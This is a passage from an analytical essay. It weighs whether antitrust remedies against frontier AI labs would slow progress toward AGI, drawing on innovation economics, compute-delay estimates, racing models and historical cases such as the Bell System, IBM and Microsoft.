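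The experiment is less encouraging about getting people to act. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43 percent said they intended to sign one, but only about 3 percent did. The statements weren't linked to any real politician, so the results don't show how voters react once they associate a position with Sanders or Trump.

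The best reply to the fear of backlash is that AI will become partisan even if people who fear extinction stay out of other people's campaigns. By Leicht's own account, when an issue becomes prominent, politicians fit it into fights they already have, so Sanders would probably have turned against AI companies anyway. A reader of Transformer suggested also appealing to the right in its own terms, for instance by warning that mass job loss would leave people dependent on government payments, with no way to better themselves through work.

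In April 2026, Leicht hoped to keep frontier safety and treaties out of public debate for a while so that officials could compromise, and admitted some qualms about whether this was democratic. But frontier safety was a public controversy by September.

### Suspicion of organized support

In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a measure that would have blocked state AI laws. Leicht attributes the vote to the senators' belief that public opposition was genuine. Right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had voiced that opposition, and the measure's supporters had no good answer to it. If AI safety groups had organized the opposition in advance, critics could have called it manufactured. Leicht thinks PauseAI's small role in the campaign is the only reason critics didn't make that charge.

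A legislator who hears from 5,000 people cares less about their votes than about how many others may share their view. If someone recruited the callers, the legislator learns little about anyone else's views, and Leicht fears that legislators would then start to discount genuine callers too. A competition authority might react the same way if it learned that a funder worried about extinction had arranged dozens of letters about a merger.

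Sherman objected in the comments that ordinary people have every right to an opinion on a danger to their families. Leicht agreed, and said the essay opposed only the strategic building of popular engagement. But that line is hard to draw, because most lasting campaigns, including many with sincere members, have donors and paid organizers. According to Leicht, officials in the Trump administration already dismissed much of the advice they could trace to large AI safety funders. The claim that legislators would also dismiss genuine constituents is a prediction, and a vote held after such funding became public would be a good test of it.

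Leicht also expects experts to suffer by association. Few people know the arguments for AI safety well, so a protest that goes wrong may shape public opinion more than years of careful research. Studies of the "radical flank effect" suggest that militant groups can help moderate ones by making them look reasonable, but only if people see the two groups as clearly separate, which is less likely when the same donors fund both.

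In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack, according to Transformer. Leicht feared this kind of association, but the attack is weak evidence about borrowed causes, since the man had written about the existential risk from AI. Transformer concluded that organizing gives angry people a better outlet, and that decades of climate activism had not led to the violence one might have expected.

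Keeping away from protesters would not have spared experts from attack, because they were under attack before there was much of a movement. Leicht notes in *The Devil You Know* (2025) that Sacks had repeatedly denounced AI safety advocates and effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible through careful reasoning and fund much AI safety work.

By March 2026, Leicht doubted that radicals could help moderates at all, because no moderate politician wanted a gentler version of the moratorium. His argument is less convincing now that senators are discussing a law to require reasonable precautions from AI developers. But those talks followed several safety failures, so they are weak evidence that the moratorium's supporters made moderate measures look more acceptable.

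### Narrow groups with members of their own

Leicht wants people who fear AGI to have allies, and recommends a mix of narrow organizations that can each credibly represent a particular group. The model is Encode, a youth advocacy organization that made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. Leicht suggests similar organizations could represent workers or artists. Such an organization is harder to take over because it has a definite purpose, and its mistakes do less damage to AI safety organizations because the public does not identify it with them. It can still give them what Leicht calls "cloud cover and political muscle".

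This leaves considerable room for the strategy of borrowing causes. Leicht mainly objects to one big movement that tries to speak for everyone, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, communities that oppose data centers and researchers who study superintelligence. Separate groups don't need that cohesion, and an established antimonopoly organization with its own supporters and purpose meets most of Leicht's conditions.

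Leicht later added that advocates should prepare good policies for politicians before an issue becomes prominent. Advocates who expect populists to demand a tax on AI use could show them in advance that higher corporate income taxes would be as popular and work better. Similarly, someone who fears AGI could help an antimonopoly group draft a merger remedy that limits an AI lab's access to compute. The group could judge for itself whether the remedy also served competition.

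A weakness of Leicht's plan is that narrow groups protect AI safety organizations only while the public sees the two as separate. If people who fear AGI secretly fund such a group and a journalist finds out, the group will look like the manufactured movement Leicht warns against. If they fund it openly, opponents can call it a front from the start, and its best defense will be a record of fighting the same companies before it got the money.

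## Whether weaker or more numerous firms would move more slowly

A campaign against corporate concentration in AI could get everything it asked for and still speed up progress toward AGI. Someone who asks an authority to undo a merger of two AI laboratories in order to slow progress expects a laboratory with less money to move more slowly, but the authority will probably expect the two laboratories to move faster because they compete.

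### What economists expect from competition

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because some of the new profits replace profits the monopolist already had. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose a search company earns $100 billion a year and could earn $120 billion by replacing search with an AI assistant. Inventing the assistant is worth $20 billion a year to that company, but it could be worth $120 billion a year to a newcomer that took over the whole market.

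Google's history seems to fit Arrow's argument. In 2017 it had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had far more money and computing power than any startup. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway. But protecting its search business is only one possible explanation for why Google fell behind. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, write that the rapid rise of language models took both of Google's AI teams by surprise. Arrow's argument also assumes that the monopolist is safe from competitors. Once ChatGPT threatened search, Google could lose its old profits whether or not it built its own assistant, so it had good reason to hurry.

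Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large companies were responsible for much of the progress in living standards. Companies pay for research because they hope to gain some market power from it, and perfect competition would remove this reward. In AI, a laboratory that spends $1 billion on training a model can charge a high price only until someone releases a model that is as good. If a free model matches it after six months, the laboratory has only those six months to earn back most of its money. An order to license the model to rivals would shorten that period and make the next training run harder to justify.

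*Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI and renewable energy, reaches a related result by modeling two developers that choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. Because they share the market, each would gain less revenue from a better system and may scale up less than a sole developer would. The case for slowing AI through break-ups depends on a result like this, but this one holds only in medium-sized markets. In a small market, only one developer ends up in the market.

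*Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025) reports a review of 95 studies with 655 estimates of how a company's size affects innovation. On average, larger companies innovated more. The paper's publisher, ITIF, is a think tank that opposes what it calls antitrust populists, and it offers this finding as a reason to leave large companies alone. Someone who wants less innovation in AI could use the same finding as a reason to break them up. The finding is weak support for either view because a huge company can still face rivals of the same size, as Google does.

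Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found evidence for both Arrow and Schumpeter. They studied 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, in an upside-down U. The peak was near the median industry, where profits after the cost of capital were about 5 percent of sales. Because innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, they checked the result using outside events such as Margaret Thatcher's privatizations and the European single market, and found much the same curve.

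Their explanation depends on how far apart the companies are technologically. When rivals are level, competition reduces what each earns without innovating, and a company can escape that competition by getting ahead. When a company is far behind, innovating only brings it level with others, and if competition is fierce, it will earn little once it catches up.

The leading AI laboratories appear closely matched. Korinek and Vipra compared the best models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic in November 2024, using a leaderboard on which people choose the better of two answers. They found that the top model would have beaten the fourth only about 58 percent of the time. On this theory, more competition among these four would make them faster, but it might discourage a laboratory that had fallen behind. Meta, for example, entered late and could make its first Llama model relevant only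 by giving it away. It could afford to do this because it earns its money from advertising, but a company without such income might have given up.

The curve is a poor guide to AI, though. Gelman (2025), in *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"*, found that the curve held up in a new analysis but depended on the assumption that it is the same for every industry. The curve also describes an industry's average innovation, whereas someone who fears AGI cares about the most advanced developer. And AI laboratories that lose money would fall beyond the most competitive end of its scale.

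Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues that Arrow's and Schumpeter's views are compatible. A company innovates when it can win customers by doing so, when it can keep enough of the benefit, and when it has the necessary resources. Shapiro concludes that if two of the very few companies doing research in an area merge, authorities should presume that innovation will slow unless the companies show otherwise. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission allowed a merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies working on an enzyme treatment for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. Shapiro thinks this presumption might well have led the commission to challenge the deal.

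By the same reasoning, undoing a merger of two leading AI laboratories would normally speed up research. The main exception is a merger that gave the laboratories resources they could not have had separately, such as the computing power that Google DeepMind (2023) cited when announcing its creation. Splitting the merged laboratory would restore a competitor but might take away some of that computing power, and the resulting delay can be roughly estimated.

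### An illustration: how long a loss of compute lasts

Suppose that a dangerous capability requires a fixed amount of compute, and that the leading developer's supply multiplies by G every year. A break-up then divides the supply by k, after which it grows at the old rate. The developer reaches the threshold later by the time its supply takes to grow k-fold:

delay in years = ln k / ln G

If k and G are both 4, the delay is one year. But developers also get more out of the same compute by improving algorithms and data. If these improvements make each unit of compute three times as effective every year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year instead of 4-fold, and the delay falls to 0.56 years, or less than seven months.

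Current estimates are higher. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page kept by a research institute that measures AI development, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better software reduces the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying these gives effective growth of 50 a year, or anywhere from 10 to 250. The delays would be as follows:

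| Compute divided by | No software progress (G = 5) | Slow software progress (G = 10) | Best guess (G = 50) | Fast software progress (G = 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 4 months | 2 months | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 10 months | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |

The best guess is that a developer that lost nine tenths of its compute would fall only seven months behind. The delay could be longer, because a developer that could no longer do very large training runs would also lose the benefit of software improvements that help mainly at that scale. A developer that lost its data centers might also have to wait for new ones, and Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build.

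These delays are for one developer, but the world reaches the threshold when the first developer does. If a rival is a month behind the leader, weakening only the leader delays AGI by at most a month, however much compute it loses. To get the delays in the table, campaigners would have to weaken all the leading developers at about the same time. Rules for the whole industry could do that, but a case against one company probably couldn't.

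A break-up may also not reduce compute much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google was operating chips equivalent to about 4 million of Nvidia's H100s at the end of 2025, and that DeepMind used slightly under half of them. An independent DeepMind could rent the same chips from Google, as Anthropic already does, without losing any compute. If it could afford only as much compute as xAI had, about 650,000 H100s' worth, its supply would fall to about a third of what it had. On the best guess for software, that would set it back a little over three months. Google would still own the chips and could use them for a new laboratory or rent them to DeepMind's rivals.

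Compute can move between firms quickly. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic one data center, with chips equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. The five best-equipped laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a rival could expand by bidding for the rest. That would be expensive, since strong demand raised chip rental prices by about 30 percent in early 2026.

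New investment could cancel the delay. If a break-up divides the leader's compute by four but makes the industry grow faster, the extra growth has to make up that factor of four by the date the threshold would otherwise have been reached. The further away that date is, the less extra growth is needed each year. With a threshold three years away, compute would have to grow about 7.9-fold a year instead of fivefold. With five years to go, 6.6-fold would be enough, and with ten years, 5.7-fold. Growth faster than that would bring AGI forward.

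Growth of 7.9-fold would be very hard to achieve soon. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is only about 2.5 times what it was a year earlier, and Epoch AI thinks frontier developers may run short of chips to take over from others within a few years. But a single well-funded rival could cancel the delay by gathering as much compute as the undivided leader would have had, even if the industry's growth rate stayed the same. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, a company that lost three quarters of its budget would regain it in a year.

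### How easily others take a leader's place

All this would matter less if frontier AI were a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. In that case, no other company could replace a weakened leader for some time. Narechania and Sitaraman, whose antimonopoly program treats AI somewhat like a railroad or a utility, think the industry has some features of a natural monopoly. Because training a model costs a great deal and each additional answer adds little to that, the company with the most customers can spread its costs over more of them. Its customers also supply data that it can use to improve its models.

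Goldstein and Salib disagree. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for a little over $5 million. That figure leaves out the cost of the research behind it, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too. They argue that companies behind the leaders can keep catching up at low cost, because each improvement in capability takes a much larger increase in compute and better methods keep lowering the cost of matching an existing model. Data from customers also matters less than it used to, since laboratories now improve their models largely by having them practice on problems in virtual environments that engineers build.

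Their argument is strongest for six-month-old models, which are not the ones that people who fear AGI worry about most. They concede that training the best model in the world is enormously expensive, but they compare the cost of one training run, perhaps $1 billion, with about $5 billion for answering users' questions, and conclude that the cost of entry is small for a market of this size. According to Anthropic's prospectus, however, at least two thirds of compute spending at the frontier goes to training, research and internal use.

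Still, newcomers have reached the frontier. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described GPT-4 as well ahead of everything else on the market. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4. One of them was xAI, which had joined the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this to mean that anyone willing to spend enough can challenge the leaders, but they expect economies of scale to favor concentration in the long run.

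They also give some evidence that rivals speed each other up. OpenAI released seven updates to GPT-4 in less than 20 months, several of them shortly after another company's model took first place on the leaderboard. Over that period it cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 percent. This shows that competition affects when companies release models and what they charge, but it is weaker evidence about research, because a company may hold back an improved model until a rival forces its release.

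If these accounts are right, weakening one company would delay progress only briefly at best. A few companies do nearly all the frontier work, but another company could take the place of any one of them.

### Carelessness and speed

Many people who fear AGI object to break-ups because more rivals might take less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked this out mathematically. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up in order to win. The model has five variables:

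- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ shows how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, a team gains little by cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

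The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose s = 1/2 and four choose s = 1/4, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent.

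In this example, disaster is more likely if every team knows every other team's capability, because the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. The chance of disaster is then 67 percent with two teams and 80 percent with four.

Having more teams is safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, for example, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues generally recommend encouraging teams to merge. They say dividing a team would be useful only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities. The researchers at Google DeepMind have worked together since 2023, so they could not forget what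 they know about each other.

The model leaves out time, so it can show that four teams are more careless than two, but not whether AI arrives sooner. Carelessness and speed are connected, since a company that skips a month of testing can release its model a month earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies that delay a release for more tests may lose customers to less cautious rivals. But a break-up could leave each laboratory poorer and therefore slower, and also more desperate, in which case AGI would come later and be more dangerous.

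Newer models do include speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who show that dividing an industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. This counts against the strategy, because competition can then speed up AI without attracting new money.

However, the loss of safety might be much larger than the gain in speed. If a laboratory that spends a tenth of its compute on safety research moved that tenth to improving capabilities, its compute for capabilities would rise by 11 percent. With effective compute growing 50-fold a year, it would reach a fixed threshold about ten days sooner, but it would lose all the safety research that depended on that compute.

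Competitors may sometimes slow down out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking companies that could both lose everything in a disaster, which becomes more likely as their AI advances beyond a level known to be safe. If the companies are equally advanced, both pause while they are only a little beyond this level, but race once they are far beyond it. Each has a reason to hold back early on because it expects that if it races, the other will too. Secrecy makes this harder, since neither can see whether the other has paused. So evenly matched rivals are not always worse than a single leader. However, the model has only two companies, and a break-up would usually leave more than two at the frontier.

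### What an independent DeepMind would do

Readers who argued about Hillebrandt's proposal to break up Google DeepMind raised most of these points without the mathematics. One assumed that the real purpose was to reduce DeepMind's access to money and compute and to free it from Google's pressure to race. This reader thought Hillebrandt would not have cited harms to consumers if AI posed no danger. Another had not taken the post to be about extinction risk, and thought a break-up would increase that risk.

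A supporter of the break-up argued that large technology companies push their laboratories to go faster because they worry less about the dangers than the people who build the systems do. DeepMind and OpenAI would therefore find it easier to agree on restraint than Google and Microsoft would. The supporter added that the laboratories had taken these partners to compete better, so leaving the partnerships alone was unlikely to produce cooperation.

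Opponents answered that Google Brain and DeepMind had been separate about a year earlier, and that a break-up would probably set them competing again. Any slowdown would then need one more company's agreement. An antitrust case that destroyed billions of dollars in value would also make executives afraid that meeting their competitors would lead to another case.

This reader also objected that a break-up could push DeepMind toward riskier work. Google's advertising pays for DeepMind, so DeepMind can afford to publish papers and make small improvements to search and phones. An independent DeepMind would have to find its own customers and might turn to military or business products, which the reader considered the most obviously risky uses of AI and a poor fit with Google's culture. Monopolies are also often complacent about using their own research, and a break-up would end that complacency.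 The reader accepted that losing Google's money and data would tend to slow DeepMind, but asked supporters to predict what an independent DeepMind would do before calling a break-up good for safety.

Events since 2024 help to assess that prediction. Google released four Gemini 4 models in little more than a month in late 2026, which counts against the claim that its wealth keeps DeepMind slow. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a laboratory without a parent company can raise large sums. Investors including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank put $110 billion into OpenAI in a single round in February 2026. An independent DeepMind would have a famous name and some of the world's best researchers, so it would probably not be short of money for long.

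It is hard to predict whether a laboratory without a parent company would show more restraint, because the evidence from independent laboratories is mixed. Anthropic has postponed training its next model for safety reasons, and OpenAI shelved a model in September that had failed its alignment tests. But both also increase their compute severalfold a year and compete hard for customers. Without a parent company, a laboratory's leaders can slow down if they want to, but they also have to answer to investors who expect growth.

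One reader thought the answer depended on how soon AGI would come, since a break-up might disrupt the industry at first and speed it up later. By late 2026, forecasters expected AGI much sooner than they had before, which strengthens the argument for anything that causes early disruption. But antitrust cases take years, so the disruption might not arrive in time.

### How the remedies compare

Break-ups are only one of the things that antimonopoly campaigners ask for, and some of the others may do more to slow the frontier.

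Blocking a cloud company's investment in a laboratory would probably cause little delay unless the laboratory also lost access to the company's chips.

Compulsory licensing or access makes the leader's research less profitable, in line with Schumpeter's argument, but gives rivals a better starting point. For someone who fears AGI, this may be the worst trade-off, because dangerous capabilities would reach more developers even if the leader slowed down.

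Utility rules, such as regulated prices and a duty to serve everyone on equal terms, have the best chance of slowing the frontier. Goldstein and Salib warn that such rules would be especially harmful to innovation in AI, because companies invest so heavily in the hope of high profits later. They mean this as an argument against the rules, but people who want delay may see it as a reason to support them. The effect depends on the rules covering the leading models and actually holding profits down. A rule that only required cloud companies to serve every laboratory equally would help smaller laboratories grow.

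A ban on mergers between laboratories would change little at first, because it would leave every company as it was, though it could slow a struggling laboratory that needed a buyer. Later it would preserve competition, and under Shapiro's presumption that would probably speed up research.

Nobody has measured the effect of any of these remedies on the pace of frontier AI, so the following judgments rest on the theory and estimates above:

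| Remedy | Effect on frontier pace in the first two years | Effect after five years or more | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up of a laboratory and its parent | Slower by weeks or a few months if the laboratory loses compute; almost none if rivals are level with it | Probably faster, with another company competing for customers | Moderate for the early effect, low for the later one |
| Blocked partnership | Slightly slower if the laboratory also loses access to chips; otherwise almost none | Unclear, since other investors may step in | Low |
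| Compulsory licensing or access | Little change for the leader; faster for those behind it | Unclear, because rivals gain while the reward for leading shrinks | Low |
| Utility rules on prices and service | Slower if investors expect lower profits | Slower if the rules cover every leading developer; otherwise research moves to the companies they leave out | Low to moderate |
| Merger ban | Almost none, unless a struggling laboratory needs a buyer | Probably faster, because more competitors survive | Moderate |

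## What past antitrust cases did to the pace of research

No court has yet broken up an AI laboratory, but economists have measured what happened to research after governments acted against earlier technology monopolies. The best evidence comes from the Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that ran most of the American telephone network until 1984. Bell also made its own equipment and funded Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell. The government sued twice, and Bell had to share its technology after the first suit and split up after the second.

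### Opening Bell's patents in 1956

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing subsidiary. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a break-up, and in January 1956 the Justice Department settled for much less. AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and to stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The licensing requirement opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents.

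Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, tested whether other inventors then built more on Bell's work. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from outside Bell with the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. Patents have to cite the older patents they build on, so the researchers counted how often other companies' new patents cited each group. The two groups were cited at similar rates from 1949 to 1954. Bell's patents began to be cited more in 1955, when companies could already see the settlement coming. The difference disappeared around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

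Over the first five years, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, but about 6 percent among large, older companies. Bell had been charging royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the sales price, so cost may not have been the main obstacle. The settlement also removed the need to negotiate licenses, which small companies are generally worse at than large ones.

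Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, considered the antitrust lawsuit against Bell one of the most important events in the history of the commercial chip industry. Bell's liberal licensing made it easier for its scientists to leave for chip companies, including the one William Shockley started in what became Silicon Valley. If Moore was right, supporting the lawsuit to slow progress in electronics would have helped speed it up.

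The gains came only outside telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. In the version published three years later, Watzinger and colleagues reached the same conclusion and described the gains as lasting. Bell's telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones, so a rival could use Bell's patents but had hardly anyone to sell to. Bell itself built somewhat less on its own patents afterwards, but the decline was too small to cancel the gains elsewhere.

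The closest equivalent in AI would be an order requiring a leading laboratory to license its models. A patent license gave a company knowledge, but a trained model also contains the results of the computing used to train it, so a license would save rivals much of that expense. They would still need their own chips to run the model or train a better one. Licensing would therefore probably help companies behind the frontier more than it would advance the frontier. The 17 percent figure is little help in estimating the size of either effect, because citations show that people used Bell's inventions but not how much sooner new products appeared.

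### Breaking up the Bell System in 1984

The Justice Department sued again in November 1974. It accused Bell of using its control of local telephone lines to shut out rival long-distance companies and equipment makers. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up local service, and seven new regional companies took it over on January 1, 1984. AT&T kept Western Electric, the long-distance network and Bell Labs.

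*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) is the best test of the claim, often made by opponents of break-ups, that breaking up Bell destroyed Bell Labs and weakened American telecommunications. It compares 232 narrow fields of technology in which Bell had received at least five patents in the decade before the lawsuit with related fields in which it had not. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicts (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 31 percent), or 1,065 extra patents a year. Other telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent, which suggests that they were doing more research and not just patenting more of it.

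If a 19 percent increase in patents meant 19 percent faster progress, the industry would have made five years' progress in about four years and two months. Patents are a crude measure of progress, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the industry gained months rather than many years.

Bell's own patenting did fall. To estimate how much Bell would have patented without the break-up, Watzinger and Schnitzer combined companies whose past patenting resembled Bell's, giving IBM a weight of 49 percent, Kodak 40 percent and General Electric 11 percent. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a drop of 24 percent. But in a similar comparison, they filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked in the top tenth by later citations, an increase of 37 percent over Bell's earlier average. IBM is an awkward choice for the comparison because the government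 dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the settlement with Bell. If IBM responded by doing more research, the comparison overstates Bell's decline.

Bell Labs also kept doing important science. Its work between 1982 and 1990 later earned four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest honor in computer science. One Turing Award went to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI.

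The data end in 1990, and Bell Labs did decline later. AT&T gave up most of it in 1996 by spinning off its equipment business as Lucent, which shrank drastically when the telecommunications bubble burst a few years later. The break-up may have contributed by taking away some of the monopoly profits that had paid for long-term research. But any such effect is hard to separate from the effects of the bubble and of managers' decisions in the dozen years between the break-up and the spin-off.

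The claim about American telecommunications is partly right. After the break-up, foreign manufacturers could sell to the regional companies. The United States went from a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 to a $2.6 billion deficit in 1988. American companies lost sales even though American inventors produced more. Breaking up an AI company could have the same mixed result, and politicians who worry about China would probably care more about the lost sales than about the inventions.

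This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a break-up would slow AI. The telephone industry as a whole shows no early slowdown in research, though some readers of Hillebrandt's proposal expected a break-up to disrupt research before speeding it up. Patenting in Bell's fields kept pace with the comparison fields through the years of litigation and started to pull ahead in 1983, before the break-up took effect. Bell's successors also produced fewer of the less important patents and more of the important ones. An AI laboratory that lost money might similarly protect its most advanced research and cut everything else.

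There are two reasons to expect a smaller acceleration in AI than in telecommunications. First, Bell's rivals had been unable to reach customers, and about 63 percent of the extra patents came from organizations that had patented before and could take advantage of the newly opened market. Laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI already reach customers, so breaking up Google would remove less of an obstacle. Second, telecommunications companies could expand their research by hiring engineers, but AI laboratories need chips, and manufacturers cannot increase production quickly. For the first year or two, a break-up might mostly move chips from one laboratory to another.

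The break-up of Standard Oil in 1911 gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that patents in oil-related fields rose by 14.9 percent relative to similar fields. Because old patent records are incomplete, they counted a field as oil-related if at least one of its patents from the 1930s had the word "oil" in its title or its owner's name. This method may be more likely to select fields that grew after the break-up for other reasons.

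### IBM and Microsoft

The cases against IBM and Microsoft are closer to AI in subject, but nobody has a good estimate of how either case affected the pace of research. Both companies were so dominant that there is no obvious comparison group.

The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolizing the market for general-purpose computers, and dropped the case 13 years later without winning anything. IBM nevertheless changed its behavior. In June 1969 it announced that it would charge separately for software it had been including with its computers, which gave independent software companies a chance to compete. When it launched its personal computer in 1981, it bought the operating system from Microsoft and let Microsoft sell it to other manufacturers too. The legal scholar Tim Wu argues that fear of antitrust enforcement influenced both decisions and so helped create the modern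 software industry.

IBM also had commercial reasons to charge for software and to buy parts from other companies. Software was becoming too expensive to give away, and the team behind the personal computer had only about a year to finish it. If Wu is right, the case sped up software development over a decade or more by making IBM leave room for other companies. Today's leading AI laboratories already compete with one another, so there may be less room to open up.

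In May 1998 the government sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, chiefly by obstructing Netscape's web browser. A judge ordered a break-up in 2000. A year later an appeals court threw out the order but agreed that Microsoft had broken the law. A settlement that a court approved in November 2002 required Microsoft to share technical information with other software companies and stop punishing computer makers that promoted rival products.

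Google was founded four months after the government filed its complaint against Microsoft. Many supporters of the case believe that Microsoft would otherwise have used Windows and its browser to steer people away from Google's search engine. That is plausible, since Microsoft's browser had almost the whole market by 2002. But Microsoft later made its own search engine the default on Windows and still never came close to Google's share, so Google might have succeeded without the case. If the case did protect Google, it helped the company that later invented the transformer.

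Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in 2019 that the antitrust lawsuit had distracted the company and that without it people would be using Windows on their phones instead of Android. This supports the idea that litigation can slow a company by occupying its managers, although Gates had a reason to blame the government for a missed opportunity. Even if he is right, the development of smartphones did not depend on Microsoft, because Apple and Google built them. An AI laboratory distracted by litigation would also have rivals ready to take its place.

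### Buying a rival to shut it down

Antitrust can also affect research by preventing acquisitions. A company sometimes buys a rival to end a project that would compete with its own products, which economists call a killer acquisition. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for such cases in the pharmaceutical industry, where researchers can follow each drug from the start of development to its launch or abandonment. The data, as described in an earlier version of the paper, cover more than 35,000 drug projects from more than 6,700 companies over about 25 years.

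Companies were less likely to keep developing a drug they had bought if they already had a similar one, especially when they faced little competition or their patents had a long time left to run. By a conservative estimate, 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions were killer acquisitions. These were unusually common just below the size at which antitrust authorities review a deal, which suggests that some buyers deliberately avoided review.

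Blocking these deals would speed up drug development. Someone who wanted to delay AGI whatever the consequences might therefore prefer that large technology companies buy promising laboratories and close them. Few people propose this, and it would probably not work well in AI. A company that shelves a drug can use the patent to keep it off the market for years, but the employees of a closed AI laboratory can take what they know to a competitor or start again with new investors.

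AI companies usually buy laboratories to use their researchers. Google's purchase of DeepMind escaped review, as small drug deals do, but it led to more research. Google expanded DeepMind and eventually put it in charge of its main AI research. The buyer's motive matters more than the size of the deal, and a company competing to build the best model has little reason to shut down a team that could help it.

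### How long cases take

An antitrust remedy could slow progress toward AGI only if it took effect before AGI was built. The table lists major American cases by the time from the government's complaint to the remedy, or to the end of the case if there was none.

| Case | Complaint | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | Supreme Court upheld the break-up, May 1911 | 4.5 |
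| Bell patents | January 1949 | Settlement, January 1956 | 7 |
| IBM | January 1969 | Government dropped the case, January 1982 | 13 |
| Bell break-up | November 1974 | Break-up took effect, January 1984 | 9.1 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Court approved the settlement, November 2002 | 4.5 |
| Google search | October 2020 | Court ordered changes in conduct, September 2025 | 4.9 |
| Meta (Instagram and WhatsApp) | December 2020 | Court ruled for Meta, November 2025 | 4.9 |
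| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | Court found a violation, April 2025; arguments over the remedy ended that November | More than 2.8 |

The Meta case most resembles a request to undo a merger of AI laboratories, because the FTC wanted Meta to sell two companies it had bought years earlier. The FTC lost, partly because the judge found that Meta now faced strong competition from TikTok. A market can change so much during a lawsuit that the original complaint fails, and the AI market changes faster than social media did.

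Authorities can block a proposed merger much faster than they can undo a completed one. In December 2021 the FTC sued to block Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. But blocking a merger does not reduce the resources a frontier laboratory already has.

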